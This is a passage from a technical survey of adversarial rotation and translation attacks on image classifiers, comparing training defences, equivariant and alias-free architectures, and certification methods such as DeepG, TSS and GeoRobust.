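On a linear classifier, the damage from a pixel perturbation is proportional to its size, so half of one attack plus half of another can't do more than the stronger attack at full size. This isn't true of rotations and shifts, because a small movement may already do most of the damage. In the example that Tramèr and Boneh use for their proof, moving the strong value to the adjacent position does the most damage. The attacker needs only 2 of the 49 positions for this move and keeps 96% of the pixel limit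 for the pixel perturbation. A network can therefore pass separate tests for rotations and pixel perturbations and still fail when an attacker combines weaker versions of both.

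## Experiments with training methods and architectures that reduce the damage

Random augmentation is the defence against rotations and shifts that needs the least computation. Each time a picture comes up in training, the program rotates and shifts it by random amounts. The network still needs only one forward and one backward pass per picture, so the extra computation is negligible.

Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on random transforms from the attack space and others on a wider range, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels (32 on ImageNet). They also used both ranges for worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transforms of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. They tested all the networks within the standard limits. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered pictures and under the grid search.

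| Training | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 26.0 | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random, up to 30° | 99.5 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Random, up to 40° | 99.3 | 97.0 | 88.8 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 33.9 |
| Worst of 10, up to 30° | 99.5 | 97.3 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
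| Worst of 10, up to 40° | 99.4 | 97.9 | 91.0 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 50.2 |

### What random augmentation fixes

Random augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it removes the common errors but leaves many rare ones. The network trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees scored 91% under a single random transform, slightly more than on unaltered pictures, but 59% under the grid. Its accuracy would fall to 80% under an attack with ten random draws, so a developer who tested it that way would find about a third of the accuracy loss that the grid finds.

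On ImageNet, grid accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The augmented network had become worse at recognising unaltered photos, which also lowers its score under attack. Its correct answers on those photos were more stable, since 50% of them stayed correct under the worst transform, compared with 41% of the ordinary network's. Accuracy rose from 45% to 47% under the worst rotation but fell from 60% to 46% under the worst shift.

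Engstrom and colleagues don't explain why accuracy on unaltered photos fell by 10 points. One possible reason is that the network trained with random augmentation almost never saw an upright photo without black borders during training. This would fit with its higher score on randomly transformed photos (69%) than on unaltered ones (66%). But worst-of-10 training draws from the same range of transforms, and the network trained that way kept 76% accuracy on unaltered photos. Some other difference, such as the length of training, may have lowered the randomly augmented network's accuracy. If so, these figures understate what random augmentation can do on ImageNet.

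The benefit also depends on how the program fills the empty areas. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Engstrom and colleagues trained augmented networks with black borders, mirror-image borders, or a random choice between the two, and ran the grid search with each kind of border.

| Borders in training | Grid accuracy, black borders (%) | Grid accuracy, mirrored borders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9 | 40.6 |
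| Mirrored | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Both | 57.0 | 52.6 |

A network trained with black borders lost 19 points when the attacker used mirrored ones, so part of what it had learned was specific to rotated pictures with black corners. A tilted camera produces neither kind of border, because the corners of its picture show more of the scene. Training on both kinds requires no extra computation and nearly matches the better specialised network in each column.

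### Training on the worst of ten draws

Worst-of-10 training shows the network more of the transforms that fool it than random augmentation does. Suppose 2% of the transforms in the attack space fool the network on a certain picture. Random augmentation trains the network on one of them in about 2% of passes through the data. Worst-of-10 training draws at least one of them in about 18% of passes, and usually selects it because errors tend to have a high loss.

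This raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59% to 69% with rotations of up to 30 degrees, and from 62% to 71% with rotations of up to 40 degrees. Yang and colleagues found a similar improvement with a different ResNet, from 58% to 71%. The improvement on ImageNet was larger, from 33% to 53%, although the unexplained weakness of the augmented network probably accounts for some of it. A wider training range helped on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on ImageNet.

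Each training picture now takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, which Engstrom and colleagues count as about a sixfold increase. By the same count, training on the worst of all 775 grid transforms would take nearly 400 times as many passes as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues expect a better search for the worst transform to improve robustness further, but Yang and colleagues gained little from simply drawing more transforms. Going from ten draws to twenty raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by 0.2 points in one of their training methods and 0.9 points in another.

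Kanbak and colleagues trained on a different worst case. They used ManiFool, their gradient search for the smallest transform that changes the classifier's prediction, to create new training pictures for a ResNet-18 that they had already trained on CIFAR-10. After one extra pass through the training set with these pictures, the network's invariance score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass with random transforms of similar size gave 1.55, and one with the original pictures gave 1.10. The ManiFool training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 0.6%.

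Because ManiFool also produced the scores, the network might only have become harder to attack with gradients. However, its error rate under random transforms, which don't use gradients, also fell, by more than 20% at one distance. Kanbak and colleagues didn't run a grid search, so their results can't be compared directly with the table above.

### Voting over random copies

Voting works on a trained network and requires no extra training. The program makes a small number of randomly transformed copies of each picture, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the picture's size. It classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. The computation needed to classify a picture therefore grows in proportion to the number of copies.

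Voting corrects errors that are scattered among correct answers. Suppose the program takes eleven independent votes and all wrong votes go to the same label. If the network errs on 20% of the copies, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, but if it errs on 60%, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, so voting increases the error rate.

The table shows grid accuracy with voting, with the change from the same network without voting in brackets.

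| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8 (−7.2) | 7.9 (+5.0) | 40.2 (+8.8) |
| Random, up to 30° | 95.3 (−0.5) | 69.7 (+10.8) | 44.5 (+11.6) |
| Random, up to 40° | 97.7 (+0.7) | 76.5 (+14.9) | 47.0 (+13.1) |
| Worst of 10, up to 30° | 97.0 (−0.4) | 77.3 (+8.2) | 56.5 (+3.7) |
| Worst of 10, up to 40° | 98.5 (+0.6) | 81.5 (+10.4) | 56.2 (+6.0) |

The ordinary MNIST network probably loses accuracy because the copies rotate a picture that the attacker has already rotated. After an attack at 30 degrees, about half of the copies rotate the picture further, to as much as 45 degrees in total. If the attacker also uses the largest shift in both directions, only about an eighth of the copies reduce the angle and both shifts. An ordinary network has never trained on pictures transformed this much, and it probably misclassifies too many of them for a majority vote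 to correct the errors.

The other MNIST rows fit this explanation. Voting slightly lowered accuracy for the two networks trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees and slightly raised it for the two trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees. The wider training range also increased the benefit of voting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Voting also changes accuracy on unaltered pictures. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 93% to 80%, because the program replaces each upright picture with rotated copies, which this network classifies less accurately. For the ImageNet network trained on random rotations of up to 30 degrees, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, because that network classifies slightly rotated photos more accurately than upright ones.

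An attacker who knows about the voting should look for transforms that fool the majority rather than a single prediction. Engstrom and colleagues don't say whether their grid search did this. If it reused the worst transforms for the network without voting, the scores in the table are probably too high. The drop on MNIST doesn't settle this, since a transform chosen against the single network could also do more damage once the voting copies rotate the image further.

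A search against the voting network could instead understate its robustness, because the votes are random. If a picture had a 0.1% chance of being misclassified by an unlucky vote at each point on the grid, an attacker making 775 attempts would see at least one error 54% of the time, even though no transform fools the network reliably. A fairer test would select the most damaging transform, resubmit it many times with fresh random copies, and report the average accuracy. Until someone runs such a test, the 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet are less certain than the results without voting.

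### Penalising a change of answer

Worst-of-10 training asks only that the network give the transformed picture the right label. Yang and colleagues add a penalty when the network's output for that picture differs from its output for the original. For each training picture, the program minimises

$$\mathcal L\big(T(x;t^*),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(x,\,T(x;t^*)\big),$$

where $t^*$ is the worst transform found and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Some versions choose the transform with the highest loss and others the one with the largest penalty. Two measures of the difference $D$ performed well:

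$$D_{\ell_2}=\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_c p_c(x')\ln\frac{p_c(x')}{p_c(x)}.$$

Here $x'$ is the transformed picture, $z$ is the list of raw scores and $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$. The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

For example, suppose a network gives an upright dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and gives the rotated dog 0.6 and 0.4. It classifies both pictures correctly, and the loss on the rotated picture is 0.51. The KL penalty adds 0.31 because the two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty would be zero if the network gave 0.6 and 0.4 for both pictures, so the network can also reduce it by lowering its confidence on the upright one. A large $\lambda$ may therefore lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, and Yang and colleagues observed this decline.

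They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photos of house numbers. The results are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random, KL penalty | 89.5 | 73.2 | 96.2 | 90.9 |
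| Worst of 10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst of 10, $\ell_2$ penalty | 90.5 | 77.1 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
| Worst of 10, KL penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

Adding the KL penalty to a single random draw raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by 15 points. This was slightly more accurate than worst-of-10 training without a penalty and took far less computation. With ten draws, the penalty removed 22% of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN.

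Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its grid accuracy on the test pictures, which makes the penalised networks look slightly better than they should. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because those networks did better over a wide range of $\lambda$. Their finer grid of 7,500 transforms also supports the ranking, since it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 2 points for worst-of-10 training and by 1.3 points for a version with a penalty.

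They also prove that, under certain conditions, robustness to rotations and shifts does not reduce ordinary accuracy. The proof sorts all pictures into groups, each containing the versions of one scene that occur in the data. Suppose every picture in a group has the same correct label. The worst-case loss depends only on the network's worst prediction in the group, so using its best prediction for the whole group does not increase that loss. If the network does this for every group, its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss, and minimising one also minimises the other.

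The proof assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to be invariant, and no loss of information when the computer redraws a picture. Each picture must also belong to only one group. An attack space centred on each picture doesn't satisfy this condition, because the 30-degree range around an upright photo overlaps the range around the same photo rotated by 20 degrees. In tests on real data, every penalised network in the table was more accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered pictures from SVHN, where the digits already vary in orientation, but less accurate on those from CIFAR-10.

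### Gradient ascent works better in training than in attacks

Yang and colleagues also replaced the ten random draws with five steps of gradient ascent from a random starting point, which takes a similar amount of computation. The table shows how accurate CIFAR-10 networks trained with each search are under the grid search.

| Training objective | One random draw | Worst of 10 | Five gradient steps |
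|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 58.3 | 71.2 | 69.7 |
| Loss on transformed picture, squared-difference penalty | 71.5 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Loss on unaltered picture, KL penalty | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.9 |

Training with ten draws produced a more robust network than training with the gradient when neither used a penalty, but the gradient did better when a penalty was added, even compared with twenty draws. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the gradient reached 52.6%, ten draws 49.3% and twenty draws 50.0%, all with a penalty.

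Gradient ascent was as weak an attack as it had been for Engstrom and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 network trained with gradient steps and no penalty was 90% accurate under a gradient attack but only 70% accurate under the grid attack. A developer who used gradient ascent for both training and testing would miss most of the remaining errors.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem. An attacker has to find the worst transform in the whole space, which gradient ascent often fails to do. The five training steps rotate the picture by at most 1.5 degrees and shift it by at most 0.15 pixels along each axis, so they only reach transforms close to a random starting point. Over many passes through the data, the regions around these starting points cover the whole space. Training on the transforms found there may flatten the narrow bumps in the loss that random draws tend to miss, and the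 penalty would help by discouraging abrupt changes in the output.

Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their maps of the angles at which networks fail give it some indirect support. Across 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the errors were more fragmented for networks trained on a mixture of original and transformed pictures without a penalty than for comparable networks trained with one.

### Rotation-equivariant networks

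Changing the network's structure is the alternative to more training. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the picture rotates the internal responses predictably, and a final step can then discard the orientation. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) tested three such designs in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*. Group-equivariant networks apply every filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and in mirror image. Harmonic networks use filters built from circular waves, which can handle any angle. Oriented response networks rotate their filters during the convolution.

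Dumont and colleagues used a smaller attack space than usual, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They report the average share of these transforms that fool a network, counting only pictures it classifies correctly when unaltered. This measures the network's performance under random transforms, not the worst one.

| Dataset | Network | Share of transforms that fool it (%) |
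|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 6.2 |
| MNIST | Group-equivariant | 3.4 |
| MNIST | Harmonic | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ResNet | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Group-equivariant ResNet | 70.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet | 6.8 |
| ImageNet | Oriented response ResNet | 5.7 |

Dumont and colleagues conclude that networks equivariant to rotations by fixed angles are significantly more robust, but there is reason for caution about their CIFAR-10 result. Shifts alone fooled their ordinary ResNet 89% of the time, whereas the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues was wrong on only 11% of pictures under random shifts of the same size.

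A further clue is that their ResNet did well on one category, birds, where fewer than 20% of transforms fooled it on any picture. Dumont and colleagues suggest that it had learned features of birds that barely change under rotation and shift. But a network that answered "bird" to almost every transformed picture would produce the same pattern, since it would be wrong on about 90% of transforms overall and right on nearly all the birds. A mismatch in how the program prepared the original and transformed pictures could cause this, so the equivariant network's 18-point advantage may be weak evidence that it handles rotation better.

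Yang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used a grid search with the standard limits. Without rotations in training, a group-equivariant ResNet scored 17% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. This small gain is unsurprising, because the design can exactly handle quarter turns, which move every pixel onto another pixel's position, but the attack stops at 30 degrees. Equivariance helped more when training included random rotations, with the equivariant network reaching 72% and the ordinary one 58%. An ordinary network trained on random transforms with the KL penalty did slightly better, at 73%. Yang and colleagues left open whether combining an equivariant network with the penalty would do better still.

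They also tested Jaderberg and colleagues' module, which straightens a picture before the network classifies it. On SVHN, a network with this module had 37% accuracy under the grid attack, and an ordinary one had 19%. When both were trained with random rotations, the network with the module reached 79% and the ordinary one 83%.

In another version, they trained a separate network to estimate the angle and shifts, then passed the straightened picture to a classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83%, higher than for any other defence in their experiments, but the test was unrealistic. The program subtracted the estimated transform from the attacker's true one and applied the remainder to the original picture, and a real defender has neither the true transform nor the original. When the program straightened the attacked picture itself, accuracy was 45%. This second transform adds to the blur and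 empty areas left by the first.

### Shift-invariant networks

Several designs are meant to remove the aliasing that makes a network's output fluctuate when a picture moves. Anti-aliasing blurs the internal responses before a layer discards positions, so that the remaining responses still represent the pattern between them. Adaptive polyphase sampling instead chooses which positions to keep based on the picture. A layer that discards every second position compares the even positions with the odd ones and keeps, for example, the set with the stronger total response. When the picture moves by one pixel, the two sets swap places and the layer keeps the same responses. This gives exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edge, but not to half-pixel shifts.

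Vision transformers have a further problem because they cut the picture into fixed patches. A shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* starts from the XCiT design and replaces the steps that react to such shifts:

1. The first layers examine every position, then remove the fastest variations before reducing the resolution.
2. Each nonlinear step temporarily raises the resolution, applies its function, removes the fast variations that this creates and lowers the resolution again.
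3. The network omits the usual labels that tell a transformer where each patch is.

XCiT's attention step needs no repair. Attention decides how a transformer combines information. Most transformers compute a weight for each pair of positions, but XCiT computes one for each pair of channels, which are different kinds of response measured at every position. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weights depend on

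$$A_{ij}=\sum_n K_{ni}\,Q_{nj},$$

where $n$ runs over positions, and $K_{ni}$ and $Q_{nj}$ are the responses of two channels at position $n$. If the picture shifts by a whole number of positions and wraps around, the same products appear in a different order, so the sum doesn't change. The paper proves that this also holds for fractional shifts if the responses contain no aliasing.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. It adds the two modified designs to the results for the ordinary XCiTs and uses the same two grids of 169 wrapped shifts.

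| Network | Unaltered | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| With adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Alias-free | 70.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| With adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The paper reports a relative accuracy loss of 2% or less for the alias-free networks, compared with 25% for the ordinary XCiT-Nano and 14% for XCiT-Small. The figures in the table imply a 28% loss for XCiT-Nano under whole-pixel shifts. Adaptive sampling loses no accuracy under whole-pixel shifts, as its design guarantees. The half-pixel grid probably overstates its robustness, because the network gives the same answer for shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 shifts on the grid amount to only four different tests.

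The protection is not quite perfect because the network keeps a standard nonlinear function, which leaves a little aliasing. Replacing that function with polynomials made XCiT-Nano almost perfectly consistent but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. The alias-free XCiT-Small also took 487 hours to train on eight graphics cards, about seven times as long as the ordinary version, which took 69 hours. The version with adaptive sampling took 98 hours.

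Wrapping gives these designs an advantage they would not have with a real camera. When a camera moves, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters on the other side. The network then receives different content, so the exact guarantees, which assume that a shift only reorders positions, no longer apply. The paper tested this by moving the cropping window over a larger photo by up to 6 pixels, and also tested small fractional shifts with bilinear sampling. In both tests, the alias-free XCiT-Small was still consistently more accurate under the worst shift than the ordinary version, the version with adaptive sampling, and the transformers CvT, Swin and ViT-Base.

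The paper tests shifts only up to about a quarter of the usual limit for rotation-translation attacks, and it tests no rotations. Its results therefore don't show how an alias-free network would do against a full grid of angles and shifts.

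## Proofs that cover a whole range of rotations and shifts

An attack can only show that a network fails. Even the accuracy left after a grid search is only an upper bound on spatial robustness, because the grid can miss errors between its points. A certificate is a proof that no transform in a stated range changes the classifier's answer on a given picture. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate, is a lower bound on spatial robustness.

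A network may be robust on a picture even when the proof fails, because the method can be too crude to show it. The true worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack.

Testing every whole-pixel shift is enough for a proof, because the usual limit of 3 pixels allows only 49 of them. Rotations and fractional shifts vary continuously, so no finite set of tests can cover them all.

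### Why a separate range for each pixel is too loose

Verifiers, which are programs that prove facts about neural networks, mostly deal with pixel perturbations. They take the lowest and highest value of each pixel and compute what the network could output. The simplest way to apply them to a rotation is to compute each pixel's range over all the angles and give those ranges to the verifier. The resulting proof is valid, but it has to cover every combination of values within the ranges, including many images that no rotation produces.

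The white stroke from the first section shows the problem. It covers pixels 3 and 4 of a black row. If the shift $d$ runs from −1 to 1 pixel, bilinear sampling gives these values:

| Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, −d) | min(1, 1−d) | min(1, 1+d) | max(0, d) |

Each of the four pixels ranges from 0 to 1, so the separate ranges allow an all-black row with no stroke and an all-white row, even though the four values always add up to 2. A 30-degree rotation has the same effect on a whole digit. Wherever a pixel's sampling point sweeps across a stroke, its range runs from black to white, so the verifier has to check digits with missing or broken strokes.

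In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) found that using a separate range for each pixel certified 7% of correctly classified MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, and none for shifts of up to 2 pixels. Their own method, DeepG, certified 88% for the rotations and 77% for the shifts.

### Bounds that follow the angle

DeepG replaces each pixel's range with two straight lines, one below and one above the pixel's brightness as a function of the angle $\alpha$:

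$$\underline w\,\alpha+\underline b\ \le\ x'_i(\alpha)\ \le\ \overline w\,\alpha+\overline b.$$

With several parameters, the lines become flat surfaces. Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method with one pixel of a digit rotated by between 0 and 45 degrees. DeepG finds the lower line as follows:

1. Compute the pixel's brightness at some random angles. Angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians gave 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
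2. Find the line that stays at or below these samples and is closest to them on average. Here it was $1.07-0.90\alpha$.
3. Limit how far the line can rise above the true curve between the samples. At angle zero this line gives 1.07, brighter than white, so it is certainly too high there. DeepG divides the range into pieces. In each one, it takes the error at the centre and adds the most that the error could grow before the edge, based on a slope limit derived from the formulas for the transform. It keeps dividing the pieces with the highest limits until the answer is precise enough. In the example, the largest error was 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
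4. Lower the line by the sum of the two. The result, $0.97-0.90\alpha$, is below the curve at every angle.

All the pixels' lines depend on the same angle or shift, which rules out many impossible pictures. For the white stroke, pixel 3 is at least $(1-d)/2$ and pixel 4 is at least $(1+d)/2$. Their sum is at least 1 at any shift, so the row can't be completely black.

The verifier then carries the lines through the network. Layers that compute weighted sums turn linear bounds directly into new linear bounds. The usual nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero, so it has a kink at zero. If a number could have either sign, the verifier encloses the kink between two more lines, which loosens the bounds somewhat. The verifier ends with a lower limit on the correct label's score minus each other label's score. If all these limits are positive, the picture has a certificate.

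The bounds loosen from layer to layer, which makes deep networks hard to certify. Balunović and colleagues certified a small ResNet on 91% of the CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly, but only for rotations of up to 2 degrees, and verification took an average of 528 seconds per image.

### Splitting the range or bending the lines

A straight line fits a short stretch of a curve better than a long one, so DeepG splits the range of angles and certifies each part separately. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reran DeepG on 100 MNIST digits with rotations of up to 30 degrees. It certified 86 digits when the parts were 6 degrees wide and 98 when they were 1 degree wide. Those 98 were all the digits that the network classified correctly. The narrower parts increased the time per digit from 48 to 211 seconds.

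Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use piecewise linear bounds instead, taking the highest of several lines as the lower bound and the lowest of several lines as the upper bound. The table compares how much each refinement tightens the bounds for pixel 5 of the stroke, whose value is max(0, d). The last column gives the area between the upper and lower bounds, which is smaller when the enclosure is tighter.

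| Enclosure of pixel 5 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate range | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One line on each side | 0 | (1+d)/2 | 1 |
| Bent bounds | max(0, d) | (1+d)/2 | 0.5 |
| Range split at d = 0 | exact | exact | 0 |

The piecewise-linear lower bound matches the curve exactly. The upper bound can't, because the curve is convex and the minimum of several lines is always concave. The bounds are restricted this way because verifiers require the region between them to be convex. Splitting the range into parts avoids this restriction, but the verifier has to run once for each part.

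In tests that did not split the range of rotations, Batten and colleagues used bent lines to certify 48% of 50 digits on a small convolutional network for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 20% using single lines. The gain from bent lines was smaller in tests that split the range. On the MNIST network from the DeepG experiments, DeepG had certified 87.8% of correctly classified digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Single lines with a tighter verifier raised this to 90.8%, and bent lines raised it to 92.9%, so more than half of the improvement came from the verifier.

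Cohen and colleagues' version, Super-DeepG, speeds up splitting. The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise the line could be moved up. Super-DeepG tries each sample as the contact point and calculates the best slope directly, for all the pixels at once on a graphics card. It also replaces the gradual refinement in step 3 with a single, evenly spaced division. It certified the same 98 digits in 0.40 seconds each, 526 times as fast as DeepG, although part of the difference is due to hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Batten and colleagues' method took 28 seconds per digit and certified fewer, so fine splitting was faster and more precise than bending on this test.

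### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier easier to certify by having it vote over many randomly altered copies of each picture, as in the voting defence in the previous section. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to geometric transforms.

The proof is simplest for whole-pixel shifts. Suppose the copies have random shifts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An attacker who shifts the picture by 2 pixels only moves the centre of that distribution by 2 pixels. Most of the old and new distributions overlap, so a large majority can't disappear. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, the answer stays the same for all shifts shorter than

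$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=3$ pixels, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the guarantee covers 3.8 pixels. Li and colleagues fill the empty border with a mirror image, because with black filling two shifts in a row don't equal one combined shift.

The overlap argument fails for rotations for a similar reason. Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees blurs it more than rotating it once by 30 degrees, and Li and colleagues call the difference interpolation error. Random rotations of an attacked picture are therefore not the same pictures as random rotations of the original.

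TSS avoids this by adding random noise to the pixels instead of random rotations. The same formula then gives a straight-line distance in pixel values within which the answer can't change. To cover a whole range of angles, TSS links many such guarantees:

1. Rotate the original picture to many evenly spaced angles $\alpha_i$.
2. At each angle, classify up to 10,000 noisy copies and check that the correct label wins by enough to guarantee a distance $R$.
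3. Prove that at every angle in between, the rotated picture is less than $R$ from one of the sampled pictures:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_i\ \|T(x;\alpha)-T(x;\alpha_i)\|_2<R.$$

The third step needs a proven limit on how fast the distance can change and a finer set of angles between the first ones. This step doesn't use the network, so the finer set takes little compute.

The samples must be close together, because small movements produce large pixel distances. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the correct label wins 95% of the votes, the guarantee covers a pixel distance of 0.41. Sliding the 20-pixel-tall stroke by one pixel produces a distance of 6.3, so the guarantee covers a slide of only 0.065 pixels in each direction. Covering one pixel of movement therefore takes about eight samples.

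Rotation also makes fill pixels appear suddenly in the corners of the image. Li and colleagues therefore black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, both in the proof and in the certified classifier's input.

A TSS certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%, because the program estimates the vote from a sample. The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so anyone who relies on it must run the network on many noisy copies of every picture.

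In return, smoothing works on large networks. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of 500 photos for rotations of up to 30 degrees. An earlier smoothing method by Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) reached 16%, and only against a random attack. But the noise reduced the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photos to 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest attack Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed classifier scored 37.8% and the ordinary one 37.0%. Smoothing therefore made robustness easier to prove on ImageNet without clearly increasing it. On CIFAR-10 it did increase robustness, with the smoothed classifier scoring 69% in the same comparison and the ordinary one 21%.

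### Is GeoRobust's lower bound a proof?

GeoRobust, the search that divides the attack space into boxes, also reports a lower limit on the margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score. Let $\ell(c)$ be the lowest margin found so far, at the centre $c$ of some box. Wang and colleagues estimate the lowest margin anywhere as

$$\ell^*=\ell(c)-\hat K\,\bar\sigma,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the distance from the centre of the box to its corner, adding up the distances along each axis. $\hat K$ is the steepest slope observed between queried points. If $\ell^*$ is positive, they count the picture as verified.

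The formula would be a valid limit for that box if $\hat K$ were the true Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change. But an observed slope is an average between two points, so it cannot exceed the true constant and is usually smaller. Suppose the margin is 2 at every angle except in a narrow dip around 10 degrees, where it is negative. GeoRobust's first three queries, at −20, 0 and 20 degrees, all return 2. The steepest observed slope is then zero and the estimated lower limit is 2, so a search that stopped there would wrongly count the picture as verified.

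The formula also covers only the box with the best result so far. A proof would need a lower limit for every box, since the worst transform may lie in another one. Wang and colleagues state this condition, but the search can't establish that it holds. They also note that the estimate changes whenever the search finds a steeper slope. A proved limit would stay valid regardless of what later queries found.

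GeoRobust's figure is therefore a careful estimate rather than a certificate. DeepG and TSS also use slope limits, but they calculate them from the formulas for the transform and the pixel values. To certify its figure, GeoRobust would need a similar limit for the whole network, and the limits that researchers can prove for large networks tend to be too loose to use.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

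Wang and colleagues compared the methods on rotations of CIFAR-10 images. They took the results for other certification methods from earlier papers and ran GeoRobust and the grid search themselves. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Up to 10° | Up to 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pixel ranges | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Fischer, Baader and Vechev | 37 | 22 |
| DeepG | 62.5 | 10.6 |
| TSS | 70.6 | 63.6 |
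| GeoRobust's estimate | 74.8 | 66.4 |
| Grid search | 74.8 | 66.4 |

These figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because they come from different trained models. The DeepG result for 10 degrees comes from a four-layer network that classified 71.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, so no method could have certified more than that. DeepG certified 88% of the pictures this network got right. TSS used a much larger ResNet with 83.2% accuracy and certified 85% of the pictures it got right, so DeepG did slightly better at 10 degrees by this measure. At 30 degrees, differences in accuracy on unaltered pictures are too small to explain the gap between DeepG's 10.6% and TSS's 63.6%, though a finer split might have helped DeepG.

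GeoRobust ran on the networks that Li and colleagues had released, but probably without the majority vote over noisy copies that TSS certifies. It took 0.72 seconds and about 244 queries per picture, which is too little time to run the network on thousands of noisy copies at each angle.

GeoRobust matched the grid search exactly, but in these tests it was close to a grid search itself. With one parameter and the settings used here, it can divide the range into at most 243 boxes. It used 244 queries on average, so it tried almost every box. In the 30-degree test, that put the angles a quarter of a degree apart. The grid search found no more errors with 2,000 points, but both methods would miss errors that occur only between the points they tested.

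Li and colleagues' own attacks on the smoothed classifier give a better idea of how tight the certificates are. Their strongest attacks left 76.4% accuracy at 10 degrees and 69.4% at 30 degrees. The true worst-case accuracy on their 500 test pictures is therefore between 70.6% and 76.4% at 10 degrees and between 63.6% and 69.4% at 30 degrees, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong.

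### Rotation and shift together

Most certificates cover one kind of transform at a time, but the standard attack combines rotation with two shifts. The table lists what each method offers and its typical running time for a single kind of transform.

| Method | Result | Rotation and shift together | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | proof | possible in principle | 2,390 s (CIFAR-10, 10°) |
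| Super-DeepG | proof | possible in principle | 2 to 8 s (CIFAR-10, 10°) |
| Bent lines | proof | possible in principle | 28 s (MNIST, 30°) |
| TSS | proof with 0.1% chance of error | certified only separately | 18 s (MNIST), 1,201 s (ImageNet) |
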